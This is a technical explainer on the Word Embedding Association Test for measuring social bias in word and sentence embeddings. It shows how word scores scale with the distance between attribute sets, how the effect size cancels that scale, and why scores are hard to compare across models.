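# Comparing Word Embedding Association Test scores across embedding models, and the role of the distance between attribute sets

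## What does the Word Embedding Association Test compute?

The Word Embedding Association Test (WEAT) is a statistical test of the associations between words in a language model. It uses the vectors, or lists of numbers, that represent words in the model to measure whether one group of words is more closely associated with a given set than another group is. For example, it can test whether *salary* and *office* are more closely associated with male terms, relative to female ones, than *wedding* and *home* are. Caliskan, Bryson and Narayanan introduced the test in *Semantics derived automatically from language corpora contain human-like biases* (2017) and used it to show that vectors learned from web text reproduce a range of biases that psychologists had documented in people. They use "bias" broadly enough to include a preference for flowers over insects, and reserve "stereotyped" for biases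 rooted in parts of human culture known to lead to harmful behaviour, but the calculation is the same for both.

Researchers now run the test on many models and often conclude that the model with the higher score is more biased. Whether that conclusion is sound depends on how the score is computed.

### Word vectors and cosine similarity

A word embedding is the vector by which a model represents a word. Words with similar meanings tend to occur near the same neighbours, so a record of a word's neighbours carries part of its meaning. *Speech and Language Processing* (Jurafsky and Martin, 2025) illustrates this with counts from Wikipedia. The numbers of times a word occurs near *computer*, *data* and *pie* form a small vector. For *information*, the counts are 3,325, 3,982 and 5; for *digital*, they are 1,670, 1,683 and 5; and for *cherry*, they are 2, 8 and 442.

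The usual way to compare two such vectors is cosine similarity, the cosine of the angle between them:

cos(u, v) = (u · v) / (‖u‖ ‖v‖)

Here u · v is the dot product of the vectors (the sum of the products of their matching entries) and ‖u‖ is the length of u. The cosine ranges from −1 for vectors that point in opposite directions, through 0 for vectors at right angles, to 1 for vectors that point the same way. For the counts above, the cosine is 0.996 between *digital* and *information* and 0.018 between *cherry* and *information*. The counts for *information* are about twice those for *digital*, but this doesn't affect the result because the cosine depends only on the vectors' directions.

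Embeddings used in practice are shorter and denser than a table of counts. GloVe, the method Caliskan and colleagues used, starts from the counts and fits a vector to each word so that dot products between vectors, plus a correction term for each word, approximate the logarithms of the counts. *Understanding the Origins of Bias in Word Embeddings* (Brunet, Alkalay-Houlihan and colleagues, 2019) describes this procedure in detail. For their 2017 experiments, Caliskan and colleagues used existing GloVe vectors trained on 840 billion words of web text, with 300 numbers for each of 2.2 million distinct words.

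GloVe and word2vec are static embeddings. Each word has one vector, so *club* the weapon and *club* the society share it. Contextual models such as BERT compute a word's vector from the sentence it appears in. *Detecting and Mitigating Indirect Stereotypes in Word Embeddings* (George, Chew and Needell, 2023) notes that contextual models have largely replaced static ones in leading systems, but that researchers still often study bias in static vectors because they are simpler and easier to reason about.

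### The psychological test behind it

WEAT is based on the Implicit Association Test (IAT), which *Measuring Individual Differences in Implicit Cognition* (Greenwald, McGhee and Schwartz, 1998) introduced to measure attitudes that people may not report or even notice. A participant sorts words with two keys, one for each hand. In the first step, for example, the left key is for flowers and the right key is for insects. In the second, the left key is for pleasant words and the right key is for unpleasant ones. The third step alternates these two tasks, so flowers and pleasant words share a key. The fourth step swaps the keys for flowers and insects, and the fifth alternates the tasks again, so insects and pleasant words now share a key. A participant who associates flowers with pleasantness will respond faster in the third step than in the fifth, and the difference in response times measures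 the strength of that association.

Caliskan and colleagues replaced the IAT's response time with cosine similarity. If the vector for *tulip* has a higher cosine with *happy* than with *rotten*, they treat that as the analogue of a quick key press. Like the IAT, their test uses lists of words instead of single ones. Caliskan-Islam, Bryson and Narayanan (2016) explained in *Semantics derived automatically from language corpora necessarily contain human biases*, the first version of the same paper, that most words have several meanings, which makes any one pairwise comparison noisy. They took their lists from the psychological studies, except for a few names that were too rare in the corpus.

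### The calculation, step by step

The test uses four lists of words. Two are the target sets, X and Y, whose associations are being tested, such as career words and family words. These must be the same size. The other two are the attribute sets, A and B, which define the contrast, such as male terms and female terms. The tester labels the sets so that the suspected stereotype links X with A and Y with B.

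The first quantity is the word score, computed for every target word w:

s(w, A, B) = (mean of cos(w, a) over all a in A) − (mean of cos(w, b) over all b in B)

The association score of a single word w measures how much more similar w is, on average, to attribute set A than to attribute set B. The score is positive if w is more similar to A, negative if it is more similar to B, and zero if it is equally similar to both.

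The second is the test statistic, which adds up the word scores in each target set and subtracts:

s(X, Y, A, B) = (sum of s(x, A, B) over all x in X) − (sum of s(y, A, B) over all y in Y)

The test statistic measures how differently the two target sets associate with the two attribute sets. It grows with the number of target words, and its main use is in a significance test.

For the strength of an association Caliskan and colleagues report a third quantity, the effect size d:

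d = [(mean of s(x, A, B) over X) − (mean of s(y, A, B) over Y)] / (standard deviation of s(w, A, B) over all words in X and Y together)

The numerator is the difference between the average score of the career words and that of the family words. The denominator is the standard deviation of the scores of all the target words. The effect size d therefore expresses the difference in standard deviations, much as a psychologist would when comparing two groups of people. George and colleagues observe that the effect size is the most common WEAT output in the literature, and it is the number that people usually mean by "the WEAT score".

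Last comes a p-value, from a permutation test. The null hypothesis is that X and Y do not differ in their relative similarity to A and B. If that were so, it should not matter which target words carry the label X and which the label Y. The tester therefore pools the target words, divides them into two equal halves (Xᵢ, Yᵢ) in every possible way, and finds the share of divisions whose test statistic exceeds the one observed:

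p = Pr[s(Xᵢ, Yᵢ, A, B) > s(X, Y, A, B)]

The text of the 2017 paper describes permuting the attribute words, but its formula permutes the target words, and later work follows the formula. A small p means that few random divisions of the target words separate them as sharply as the real one does. It doesn't measure the strength of the association, because with long word lists a slight but consistent difference in association can produce a very small p.

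Two lists of 25 words allow more than a hundred trillion divisions, so programs have to estimate p from a sample of them. The original code drew 100,000 random divisions, fitted a normal curve to their statistics and took p from the curve's tail. In *On Measuring Social Biases in Sentence Encoders*, May, Wang and colleagues (2019) found that their data did not always fit a normal curve. The paper's *Supplementary Materials* describe a direct count instead. This count uses every division when there are at most 100,000 and a sample when there are more, and it includes divisions that tie with the observed one.

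### A small example by hand

Let X be {salary, office}, Y be {wedding, home}, A be {he, man} and B be {she, woman}. Suppose a model gives the following invented cosines.

| Target word | he | man | she | woman | Mean with A | Mean with B | Word score |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| salary | 0.30 | 0.26 | 0.19 | 0.17 | 0.28 | 0.18 | 0.10 |
| office | 0.33 | 0.31 | 0.27 | 0.25 | 0.32 | 0.26 | 0.06 |
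| wedding | 0.21 | 0.23 | 0.35 | 0.33 | 0.22 | 0.34 | −0.12 |
| home | 0.29 | 0.31 | 0.35 | 0.33 | 0.30 | 0.34 | −0.04 |

The career words average (0.10 + 0.06) / 2 = 0.08 and the family words average (−0.12 − 0.04) / 2 = −0.08, so the numerator of d is 0.08 − (−0.08) = 0.16. The test statistic uses sums instead of averages, so it is 0.16 − (−0.16) = 0.32.

The denominator is the standard deviation of the four scores. Their mean is zero, so the variance is the average of their squares, (0.0100 + 0.0036 + 0.0144 + 0.0016) / 4 = 0.0074. The standard deviation is the square root of this, about 0.086, and the effect size is 0.16 / 0.086, or about 1.86.

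The effect size is high because the two groups are well separated relative to their scatter. Dividing by the scatter cancels out the absolute size of the scores, which is small here. No word score in the table is further from zero than 0.12, and *home* is nearly as similar to the male terms as to the female ones.

There are only six ways to divide four words into two labelled pairs, and the observed division has the highest statistic. The strict formula counts only divisions with a higher statistic than the observed one, so it gives p = 0. May and colleagues' rule also counts ties, so it gives p = 1/6. With so few divisions, the test cannot provide much evidence, even if d is large.

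The effect size d also depends on which lists are called targets. With *he* and *man* as X, *she* and *woman* as Y, and the career and family words as attributes, the same sixteen cosines give the same numerator of 0.16. But the denominator is now the standard deviation of the four gender terms' scores, so d rises to 1.95.

### Which standard deviation?

The standard deviation has two common formulas. The population version, used in the example above, divides the sum of squared deviations by the number of words n, while the sample version divides it by n − 1. Using the sample version on the same vectors raises the denominator of d to 0.099 and lowers d from 1.86 to 1.61.

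Both versions are in use. According to the supplement by May and colleagues, the original code used the sample version, and they did the same. Brunet and colleagues also specify it. *Semantic Properties of Cosine Based Bias Scores for Word Embeddings* (Schröder, Schulz and colleagues, 2024) uses the population version, under which d always lies between −2 and 2. The sample version of d equals the population version times √((n − 1)/n), where n is the number of words in both target sets combined. This makes it about 3 per cent smaller for 16 target words and 1 per cent smaller for 50. The difference is small for most published lists, but anyone comparing two papers should first check that both use the same version.

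### The original results

On GloVe vectors, Caliskan and colleagues found an effect size of 1.50 for flowers and insects against pleasant and unpleasant words, compared with 1.35 in an IAT with 32 participants. For European American and African American names against the same attributes, the effect size was 1.41 on the vectors and 1.17 in the IAT. The largest effect on the vectors was 1.81, for male and female names against career and family words, compared with 0.72 in an online IAT with about 39,000 participants.

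Caliskan and colleagues warn that IAT and WEAT effect sizes are not directly comparable, because the "subjects" in WEAT are words. Both are labeled d, but they are in different units, because the IAT's standard deviation comes from people's response times and WEAT's comes from the variation among sixteen names in one set of vectors. The last pair of values therefore doesn't show that the vectors are more than twice as biased as the people.

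Comparing two sets of vectors is less obviously a problem, and the first version of the paper already did so. Caliskan-Islam and colleagues repeated all their tests on word2vec vectors trained on Google News and again found significant, large effects. They also measured how strongly each occupation word in a list leaned towards one gender, and found a correlation of 0.88 between the two embeddings. This is good evidence that the embeddings order occupations in much the same way, but it doesn't show which has the stronger associations, because doubling every score in one model would leave the correlation unchanged.

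### From words to sentences

The original test is not well suited to contextual models and sentence encoders (models that turn a whole sentence into one vector), because they are built to read text rather than isolated words. May and colleagues adapted it as the Sentence Encoder Association Test (SEAT). They insert each target and attribute word into bland templates, so that *Katie* becomes "This is Katie." and *love* becomes "There is love.", and then apply the WEAT formulas unchanged to the sentence vectors.

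May and colleagues ran SEAT on seven encoders. On the sentence version of the names and careers test, plain averages of GloVe vectors scored 1.74, the Universal Sentence Encoder 0.83, GPT 0.35 and BERT 0.08. The lower scores of the newer models may not mean that they were less biased. May and colleagues caution strongly against treating the scores as an absolute measure, and hold that the test can detect bias but cannot show its absence. Some of their other results support this caution. The Universal Sentence Encoder's score drops from 0.83 to 0.02 when the same words appear without templates. BERT's sentence vectors yield a p-value of 0.00001 for mathematics and art against gender but 0.14 for science and art, although the two tests should give similar results. One explanation they offer is that cosine is a poor measure of similarity in these models.

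Even with static vectors, identical word lists and the same formula for the standard deviation, effect sizes from two models may not be comparable. Schröder and colleagues argue that comparing bias between models requires a score whose extreme values do not depend on how each model places the attribute words. The score of a single word fails this condition because it scales with the distance between the two attribute sets. The effect size meets it, but only by dividing by a standard deviation that also differs from model to model. If the same test gives d = 1.2 for model 1 and d = 0.8 for model 2, model 1 may therefore not be the more biased of the two.

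## Why does a word's score depend on the distance between the attribute sets?

The word score s(w, A, B) is the difference between two average cosines. Schröder and colleagues prove that it always equals the product of two numbers: the cosine between the word and the direction from the average of B to the average of A, and the distance between those averages. This distance depends only on the attribute words, so if one model places the male and female terms further apart than another, a word that leans towards either set at the same angle in both models will score further from zero in the first.

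### Splitting the score into two factors

The proof takes only a few lines. The cosine between a word w and an attribute word a is the dot product of their vectors after each has been scaled to length 1:

cos(w, a) = (w / ‖w‖) · (a / ‖a‖)

The word score averages this over every a in A. The scaled vector w / ‖w‖ is the same in every term, so averaging the dot products gives the same result as averaging the attribute vectors first and taking a single dot product:

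mean of cos(w, a) over all a in A = (w / ‖w‖) · â

Here â is the mean of the unit vectors a / ‖a‖. Defining b̂ in the same way for B and subtracting gives

s(w, A, B) = (w / ‖w‖) · â − (w / ‖w‖) · b̂

s(w, A, B) = (w / ‖w‖) · (â − b̂)

The dot product of any two vectors is the cosine between them times both their lengths. Since w / ‖w‖ has length 1, only the length of â − b̂ remains:

s(w, A, B) = cos(w, â − b̂) · ‖â − b̂‖

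The vector â − b̂ is the bias direction, and its length ‖â − b̂‖ is the attribute distance. The cosine between a word's vector and the bias direction measures how closely they line up, and multiplying it by the attribute distance gives the word's score.

In the worked example of the previous section, *salary* scored 0.10 and *wedding* scored −0.12. Suppose the attribute distance in that model is 0.80. Then *salary* has a cosine of 0.125 with the bias direction, and *wedding* has a cosine of −0.15. If a second model had the same cosines but an attribute distance of 0.40, the scores would be half as large, at 0.05 for *salary* and −0.06 for *wedding*.

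This dependence is not a problem within one model as long as the attribute sets stay the same. Every word's score is then multiplied by the same positive factor, which doesn't change the scores' signs, their order or the ratio between any two of them. For example, the score for *wedding* is 1.2 times as far from zero as the score for *salary* in both models above. The dependence becomes a problem when someone compares the size of a score across models.

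The derivation needs only vectors and a difference between mean cosines, so it also applies to versions of the test for other kinds of data. *Calibrating WEAT Against Anisotropy* (2026) lists adaptations for sentences, images, speech and generated video, and notes that they all rely on cosine similarity and share its geometric artifacts.

### What it means for a score to be magnitude-comparable

A cosine lies between −1 and 1, so the factorisation also gives the limits of the word score, which don't depend on the target words. The score ranges from −‖â − b̂‖, for a vector that points directly opposite the bias direction, to ‖â − b̂‖, for one that points exactly along it.

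For comparing models, Schröder and colleagues require a bias score to be magnitude-comparable, meaning that, for a fixed number of target words, its maximum and minimum are the same for all attribute sets. They reason that a statement such as "model 1 is more biased than model 2" should depend on how the target words relate to the attributes, not on where the attribute words lie in each model. The word score fails this requirement because its maximum is the attribute distance. A score of 0.30 is the highest possible in a model whose attribute distance is 0.30, but less than a third of the highest possible when the distance is 1.00.

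This definition takes the maximum over every possible vector in the space, including vectors that no word has, so the scores of real words may be far below it. The distance between the attribute sets still affects those scores, because it multiplies every score, not just the extreme ones.

The requirement also applies within a single model when the attribute sets change. A word's score for male against female terms and its score for pleasant against unpleasant terms have different limits, so the larger score does not necessarily show the stronger lean. The same problem arises when comparing scores before and after debiasing, which alters the vectors to try to remove bias. If a method halves the attribute distance by moving the male and female terms closer together, but doesn't change the target words' cosines with the bias direction, all the word scores will halve. The method will appear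 to have removed half of the bias even though the words lean as strongly as before.

Schröder and colleagues describe the requirement as necessary for comparison, but it is not sufficient. A score that can only be 1, 0 or −1, according to whether a word is closer to A, equally close to both sets or closer to B, meets it. The limits of this score are the same for any two attribute sets with different averages, but it gives no information about the size of a bias.

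One argument for leaving the attribute distance in the score is that some systems use cosines directly. Schröder, Schulz and colleagues (2021), in *Evaluating Metrics for Bias in Word Embeddings*, give document clustering and text similarity as examples. In every model, a word score of 0.20 means that the word's average cosine with A is 0.20 higher than with B. If such a system compares a document about nurses with documents about men and about women, the raw difference in cosine may be what affects its output, and a model with a larger attribute distance may produce larger differences.

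This argument is sound for questions about raw cosines, but it doesn't support the usual conclusion that the model with the higher score has learned a stronger stereotype. A higher score can come from target words that lean further towards one gender, from gender terms that are further apart, or from both. Even for a system that uses cosines, the effect of a difference of 0.07 depends on how much the model's other cosines vary. That difference could reorder many search results if most cosines lie between 0.90 and 0.95, but very few if they range from 0 to 0.8.

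### One male word and one female word

The effect is easiest to see when each attribute set contains a single word. Let A be {he} and B be {she}, and let θ be the angle between their vectors. The means â and b̂ are then just the two unit vectors, and the squared distance between them is

‖â − b̂‖² = 1 + 1 − 2 cos θ = 4 sin²(θ/2)

so the attribute distance is 2 sin(θ/2). It grows from 0, when the two words have the same direction, to 2, when they point in opposite directions.

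An occupation word can have the same cosine with the bias direction in two models, say 0.2, and still get different scores. In model 1, the angle between *he* and *she* is 60°, so the attribute distance is 1.00 and the word scores 0.20. In model 2, the angle is 20°, so the attribute distance is 0.35 and the word scores 0.07. Someone who compared only the scores would conclude that the word is almost three times as biased in model 1. The table gives results for these and other angles.

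| Angle between *he* and *she* | Cosine between them | Attribute distance | Score of a word with cosine 0.2 to the bias direction | Score of *he* itself |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10° | 0.98 | 0.17 | 0.03 | 0.02 |
| 20° | 0.94 | 0.35 | 0.07 | 0.06 |
| 60° | 0.50 | 1.00 | 0.20 | 0.50 |
| 90° | 0.00 | 1.41 | 0.28 | 1.00 |
| 180° | −1.00 | 2.00 | 0.40 | 2.00 |

In 2021, Schröder and colleagues used this one-word case to prove that the scores are not comparable, and they gave the general factorisation later in the same paper. They placed *secretary* in the same plane as *he* and *she*, at an angle α from *she*, so the size of its score is |cos α − cos(θ − α)|, where θ is the angle between *he* and *she*. They observed that the maximum of this expression over α depends on θ. A standard trigonometric identity turns the expression into 2 sin(θ/2) · |sin(θ/2 − α)|. The first factor is the attribute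 distance, and the second is the size of the word's cosine with the bias direction.

A word's score is highest when the word is at right angles to the line midway between *he* and *she*, so *he* does not usually have the highest possible score, even though it is the only male term. If θ is the angle between *he* and *she*, the score of *he* is 1 − cos θ, which is 0.50 at 60° and 0.06 at 20°.

When *he* and *she* are 60° apart, *he* has a cosine of 0.50 with the bias direction, so an occupation word with a cosine of 0.2 leans much less towards the male side than *he* does. When they are 20° apart, *he* has a cosine of only 0.17, so an occupation word with the same cosine of 0.2 leans further than *he* does. The two models may therefore not be equally biased, even though the occupation words have the same cosine with the bias direction. The example does show that the angle between *he* and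 *she* can, by itself, make one word score nearly three times as large as another.

### What the attribute distance contains

With longer lists, the attribute distance depends on how similar the words in each set are to one another as well as on how similar the two sets are. Expanding the square gives

‖â − b̂‖² = â · â + b̂ · b̂ − 2 (â · b̂)

Each of these dot products is an average of cosines. Because â is the mean of the unit vectors in A, â · â is the mean of cos(a, a′) over all ordered pairs of words from A, including each word paired with itself. The same applies to b̂ · b̂, while â · b̂ is the mean of cos(a, b) over all pairs with one word from each set. So

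(attribute distance)² = (mean cosine within A) + (mean cosine within B) − 2 × (mean cosine between A and B)

The distance is large when the terms within each set, male or female, are similar to one another and the two sets are dissimilar. When â and b̂ coincide, the distance is zero, every word scores zero, and there is no bias direction.

The distance of 0.80 in the earlier example could arise from the following cosines. Suppose *he* and *man* have a cosine of 0.64, as do *she* and *woman*. Each set has four ordered pairs, two of which pair a word with itself and have a cosine of 1, so the mean within each set is (1 + 1 + 0.64 + 0.64) / 4 = 0.82. Suppose also that the cosine is 0.60 for *he* and *she* and for *man* and *woman*, and 0.40 for *he* and *woman* and for *man* and *she*. The mean between the sets is then 0.50. The squared distance is 0.82 + 0.82 − 2 × 0.50 = 0.64, so the distance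 is 0.80.

The length of the lists also matters because the self-pairs count. They make up half of the pairs within a set of two words, but only 4 per cent of the pairs within a set of 25. Suppose a tester extends both lists in the example to 25 words, and the average cosine stays at 0.64 between different words from the same set and 0.50 between words from different sets. The mean within each set falls from 0.82 to about 0.65, and the attribute distance falls from 0.80 to 0.56. A word with the same cosine to the new bias direction as to the old one would lose about 30 per cent of its score. Two studies of the same model can therefore obtain word scores of different sizes only because one used more gender terms.

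The mean cosine within a set cannot exceed 1, so the squared attribute distance cannot exceed 2 minus twice the mean cosine between the sets. For example, if the mean cosine between male and female terms is 0.95, the distance is at most 0.32. The distance must therefore be small in models with strong anisotropy, where even unrelated words have high cosines.

The attribute distance differs from the average distance between a word in A and a word in B, though the two are easy to confuse. In their 2021 paper, Schröder and colleagues write that the extremes of the word score depend on "the average distance between bias attributes", which suggests the average distance between words, but their formulas use the attribute distance. In the example, unit vectors with a cosine of 0.60 are 0.89 apart and those with a cosine of 0.40 are 1.10 apart, so the average distance between a male and a female word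 is 0.99, while the attribute distance is 0.80.

The average pairwise distance can never be smaller than the attribute distance, and it can be much larger. If A and B were the same list of varied words, the attribute distance and every word score would be zero, but the average pairwise distance would still be positive because most pairs would consist of two different words. The two distances differ because scatter within the sets adds to the pairwise distances but cancels out when the vectors are averaged. Correcting a word score for the attribute distance, as the SAME score does by dividing by it, therefore requires averaging the vectors before measuring the distance.

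### Sums and averages of word scores

The test statistic adds up word scores, so it contains the same factor. If x̂ and ŷ are the means of the unit vectors in the target sets, the difference between the average score of X and the average score of Y is

(x̂ − ŷ) · (â − b̂) = cos(x̂ − ŷ, â − b̂) · ‖x̂ − ŷ‖ · ‖â − b̂‖

The test statistic is this difference times the number of words in each target set. *Analysis of Word Embedding Bias Metrics*, part of the documentation for the Responsibly software toolkit, derives an equivalent formula and interprets the statistic as the association between two directions, such as from science to art and from male to female. The formula is symmetric in the two pairs of sets, so exchanging targets and attributes in the previous section's example left the numerator of d at 0.16.

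Suppose that eight career words each have a cosine of 0.2 with the bias direction and eight family words each have a cosine of −0.2. If the attribute sets contain only *he* and *she*, and these are 60° apart, the difference between the averages is 0.40 and the test statistic is 3.20. If they are 20° apart, the difference falls to 0.14 and the test statistic to 1.11. Averaging over more target words would not reduce the gap between the 60° and 20° results, because the attribute distance scales every word's score by the same factor.

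The distance between the attribute sets does not affect the p-value, however. The permutation test shuffles the target words and leaves A and B as they were, so every shuffled statistic contains the same attribute distance as the observed one, and the share that exceeds it does not change. Responsibly suggests that the length of the bias direction might matter in this test because it changes with each check, but that would be true if the test shuffled the attribute words instead. The distance also cancels in the effect size d, because the denominator contains it too.

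Some researchers report scores without this cancellation. *Gender Representation and Bias in Indian Civil Service Mock Interviews*, a 2024 paper, defines its "WEAT score" as the difference between the mean word scores of X and Y, with no division by a standard deviation. *Bias Measurement*, the guide to the WEFE software library for testing embeddings, includes an example comparing female and male terms against family and career words, in which the library returns an unstandardised value of 0.317 as its main result and lists the effect size, 0.678, separately. Two papers that report a "WEAT score" may therefore be using different quantities, and only the effect size cancels out the attribute distance.

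*Linguistic Triggers of Gender and Racial Bias in Open-Weight LLMs* (2026) plots individual scores for 20 agentic job postings (stressing qualities such as assertiveness) and 20 communal ones (stressing qualities such as care for others) in two embedding models, Gemma-embedding and Qwen3-embedding. Each plot includes the effect size and p-value. Readers can safely compare which postings lean male in each model and how the postings rank. But if the points spread more widely in one plot, the reason could be that the model places its male and female terms further apart.

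### The distances reported for ten language models

In 2024, Schröder and colleagues examined how much the attribute distance varies between real models. They reported a "mean attribute difference" for ten pretrained language models, using 25 pairs of gender terms such as *man* and *woman*. They label this difference with the same symbol, ‖â − b̂‖, as the factor in their theorem.

| Model | Reported distance |
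|---|---|
| distilroberta-base | 0.198 |
| roberta-base | 0.235 |
| distilbert-base-uncased | 0.433 |
| electra-base-generator | 0.518 |
| bert-base-uncased | 0.568 |
| openai-gpt | 0.728 |
| gpt2 | 0.842 |
| albert-base-v2 | 1.123 |
| bert-large-uncased | 1.123 |
| xlnet-base-cased | 5.206 |

The highest value is 26 times the lowest, and Schröder and colleagues conclude that differences this large rule out comparing the size of word scores between models. But the highest value, 5.206, cannot be the factor in their theorem, which is the distance between the means of two sets of unit vectors. Each mean has a length of at most 1, so the two can be at most 2 apart, and only if all the vectors in A point one way and all those in B point the opposite way.

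This is unlikely to be a typing error, because the text of the paper repeats 5.206 as one of the two extremes (although it calls the model xlnet-base-uncased), and the published conference version has the same ten values as the preprint. The calculation more likely averaged the models' raw vectors without first scaling them to length 1. If *he* has length 3, *she* has length 4 and the angle between them is 60°, the distance between the raw vectors is 3.61, while the distance between the unit vectors is 1.00. Multiplying every vector in a model by ten would also multiply the raw distance by ten, but it would leave the cosines, and therefore the word scores, unchanged.

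If this explanation is right, the other nine values are probably wrong too, even though they are below 2. The two values of 1.123 are doubtful in any case. For unit vectors, a distance of 1.123 would require the average cosine between male and female terms to be at most 0.37, and lower still if the terms within either set differ at all in direction. An average that low would be surprising for lists of matched pairs, which Schröder and colleagues intend to differ only in gender. It is also a little odd that two different models agree to three decimal places, which may be a coincidence or a copying mistake.

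Schröder and colleagues have released a notebook for the paper's experiments, so recomputing the ten distances from unit vectors should show whether the values are correct. Until someone does, they are not suitable for converting word scores from one model to another. Even their order may be wrong, because a model with long vectors could have a large raw distance and a small attribute distance. It therefore isn't safe to infer that word scores have narrower limits in roberta-base than in gpt2.

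The table still supports the weaker claim that these models represent the same gender terms differently, in the lengths of their vectors, the angles between them or both. The theorem doesn't depend on the table. Two models with different attribute distances have different limits for their word scores, and there is no reason to expect separately trained models to have the same limit. It remains uncertain whether the distances typically differ by 10 per cent or by a factor of ten. A 10 per cent difference would matter little when one score is three times another, but a tenfold difference could reverse most comparisons.

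Measuring the attribute distance requires only the attribute words. The tester scales each of their vectors to length 1, averages the vectors in each set, subtracts one average from the other and takes the length of the result. Computing the distance from the mean cosines within and between the sets should give the same number. The distance must lie between 0 and 2, and no word score in that model can exceed it in absolute value.

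## Does the effect size remove that dependence?

The effect size d does not depend on the attribute distance. The distance multiplies both the numerator and the denominator of d, so it cancels, and two models that differ only in the distance between the male and female terms have the same d. But dividing by the standard deviation also cancels any other factor that scales all the word scores equally, including the strength of the target words' associations. A model with weak associations can therefore have the same effect size as a model with strong ones, or a higher one.

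### What the division cancels

Write D for the attribute distance and c(w) for the cosine between a word and the bias direction, so that each word score is D × c(w). Then

d = [D × (mean of c over X) − D × (mean of c over Y)] / [D × (standard deviation of c over all target words)]

and D drops out, provided it is not zero. In the worked example with *salary*, *office*, *wedding* and *home*, halving the attribute distance would halve all four word scores, the difference between the group averages and the standard deviation, and d would stay at 1.86.

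Replacing every word score s(w) with k × s(w) + m, for any positive constant k and any constant m, doesn't change d. The factor k cancels as before. Subtracting one average from the other removes m from the numerator, and m doesn't affect the standard deviation because it shifts every score and their mean by the same amount.

| Scores | *salary* | *office* | *wedding* | *home* | Difference between group averages | Standard deviation | d |
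|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 0.10 | 0.06 | −0.12 | −0.04 | 0.16 | 0.086 | 1.86 |
| Divided by ten | 0.010 | 0.006 | −0.012 | −0.004 | 0.016 | 0.0086 | 1.86 |
| Raised by 0.20 | 0.30 | 0.26 | 0.08 | 0.16 | 0.16 | 0.086 | 1.86 |

The scores in the second row could come from a model whose attribute distance is a tenth as large, or from one with the original attribute distance in which the target words' cosines with the bias direction are a tenth as large. The effect size d is 1.86 in both cases, even though the target words align with the bias direction as strongly as before in the first model and the stereotype has almost disappeared in the second.

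In the third row all four words lean male. A positive d means only that the career words lean further towards the male terms than the family words do, which is possible even if every word leans male. Someone who saw only the effect size would probably assume, wrongly, that *wedding* and *home* lean female.

### Why d lies between −2 and 2

Schröder and colleagues prove that d lies between −2 and 2 by solving a constrained optimisation problem. There is a shorter route through the variance. Let Δ be the difference between the average scores of X and Y, and let σ² be the average of the variances within the two sets. Because the sets are the same size, the average of each lies Δ/2 from the overall mean, and the variance of all the scores together is

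(standard deviation)² = σ² + Δ²/4

In the worked example, the variance is 0.0004 within the career words and 0.0016 within the family words, so σ² is 0.0010. Adding Δ²/4 = 0.0064 gives 0.0074, as before.

Since σ² cannot be negative, the standard deviation is at least half the size of Δ, so d, which is Δ divided by the standard deviation, lies between −2 and 2. It reaches 2 or −2 when every word in X has one score and every word in Y has another. Adding the same amount to every score doesn't change d, so the two scores don't need to be exact opposites, although Schröder and colleagues write that they do. For example, if every career word scored 0.30 and every family word scored 0.29, d would be 2.

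These limits are the same for any two attribute sets with different averages, so d is magnitude-comparable by the definition in the previous section.

Magnitude-comparability is only a necessary condition for comparing models. In the 2021 paper, Schröder and colleagues argue that WEAT is not sufficient for comparing models, even though d meets that condition. This is consistent with their statement in the introduction that WEAT's flaws make its results "incomparable between different embeddings".

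Equal limits are not enough to make effect sizes comparable across models. Suppose that in model 1 the two career words have cosines of 0.40 and 0.20 with the bias direction, and the two family words have cosines of −0.20 and −0.40. In model 2 the cosines are 0.021, 0.019, −0.019 and −0.021. The effect size is 1.90 in model 1 and 2.00 in model 2, with the same limits in both. Model 2 has the higher effect size, although its cosines are on average a fifteenth as large, because its scores are more uniform within each set.

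### What the effect size measures

If each target word is labelled 1 for X and 0 for Y, the correlation between the labels and the word scores is d/2, provided that the sets are the same size and the standard deviation uses the population formula. The effect size therefore measures how well a word's set predicts its score. Squaring d/2 gives the share of the variance in scores that set membership explains. This share is 86 per cent when d is 1.86, 36 per cent when d is 1.2 and 16 per cent when d is 0.8.

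A correlation can't exceed 1, so d rises more and more slowly as the sets move apart. Let r be the difference between the group averages measured in within-group standard deviations, r = Δ/σ. This is close to Cohen's d, the standard effect size in psychology, which has no upper limit. Dividing the top and bottom of the WEAT effect size by σ gives

d = r / √(1 + r²/4)

| Difference between the averages, in within-group standard deviations (r) | Effect size d |
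|---|---|
| 0.5 | 0.49 |
| 1 | 0.89 |
| 2 | 1.41 |
| 4 | 1.79 |
| 10 | 1.96 |

When separation is weak, d nearly equals r, but at the top of the scale r can rise from 4 to 10 while d rises by only 0.17. Equal differences in d therefore don't represent equal differences in separation. An increase in d from 0.2 to 0.3 requires r to rise by 0.10, while an increase from 1.8 to 1.9 requires it to rise by almost 2.

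Caliskan and colleagues' effect sizes of 1.81 for names and careers and 1.50 for flowers and insects correspond to r values of about 5.3 and 2.3, after an adjustment for the sample formula. The names are therefore more than twice as well separated relative to their scatter, even though the two effect sizes look fairly close. But r still doesn't measure how strong the associations are because, like d, it stays the same when the scores are stretched or shifted.

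In 2021, Schröder and colleagues went further and wrote that d depends only on the variance within the groups, not on the difference between the group averages. This is wrong in general, because the formula gives a larger d for a larger difference when σ is fixed. Their statement holds only when there is no variance within the groups, in which case d is 2 or −2 however small the difference is.

A test with one word in each target set is always such a case. If X is {salary} and Y is {wedding}, neither set can have any scatter, so d is 2 whenever *salary* has the higher score and −2 whenever it has the lower one. The effect size therefore shows only which word scores higher, and it is the same whether the two scores are 0.30 and −0.30 or 0.0002 and 0.0001.

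The sample formula for the standard deviation lowers the maximum effect size to 2√((n − 1)/n), where n is the total number of target words. The maximum is 1.41 for two words, 1.73 for four, 1.94 for sixteen and 1.98 for fifty, so an effect size of 1.73 is the highest possible in a test with four words but not in a test with sixteen. This affects comparisons between studies that use different numbers of target words. It doesn't affect magnitude-comparability, which Schröder and colleagues define for a fixed number of target words.

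The number of words also determines how large d is likely to be by chance. If a tester assigns the labels X and Y at random, d averages zero with a standard deviation of 2/√(n − 1), which is 0.52 for sixteen words and 0.29 for fifty. Roughly one random division in six gives a d above 0.5 with sixteen words, compared with about one in twenty-five with fifty. The permutation test takes this into account. The standard deviation in the denominator of d is the same for every division of the same words, so the p-value is also the share of divisions with a higher d than the observed one.

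### An effect size of zero when words are biased

Schröder and colleagues also require a bias score to be unbiased-trustworthy, meaning that it takes its "no bias" value if and only if every target word is equally similar to all the attribute sets. They want the score to reflect every biased word because one word's bias can cause harm even if the biases cancel out on average.

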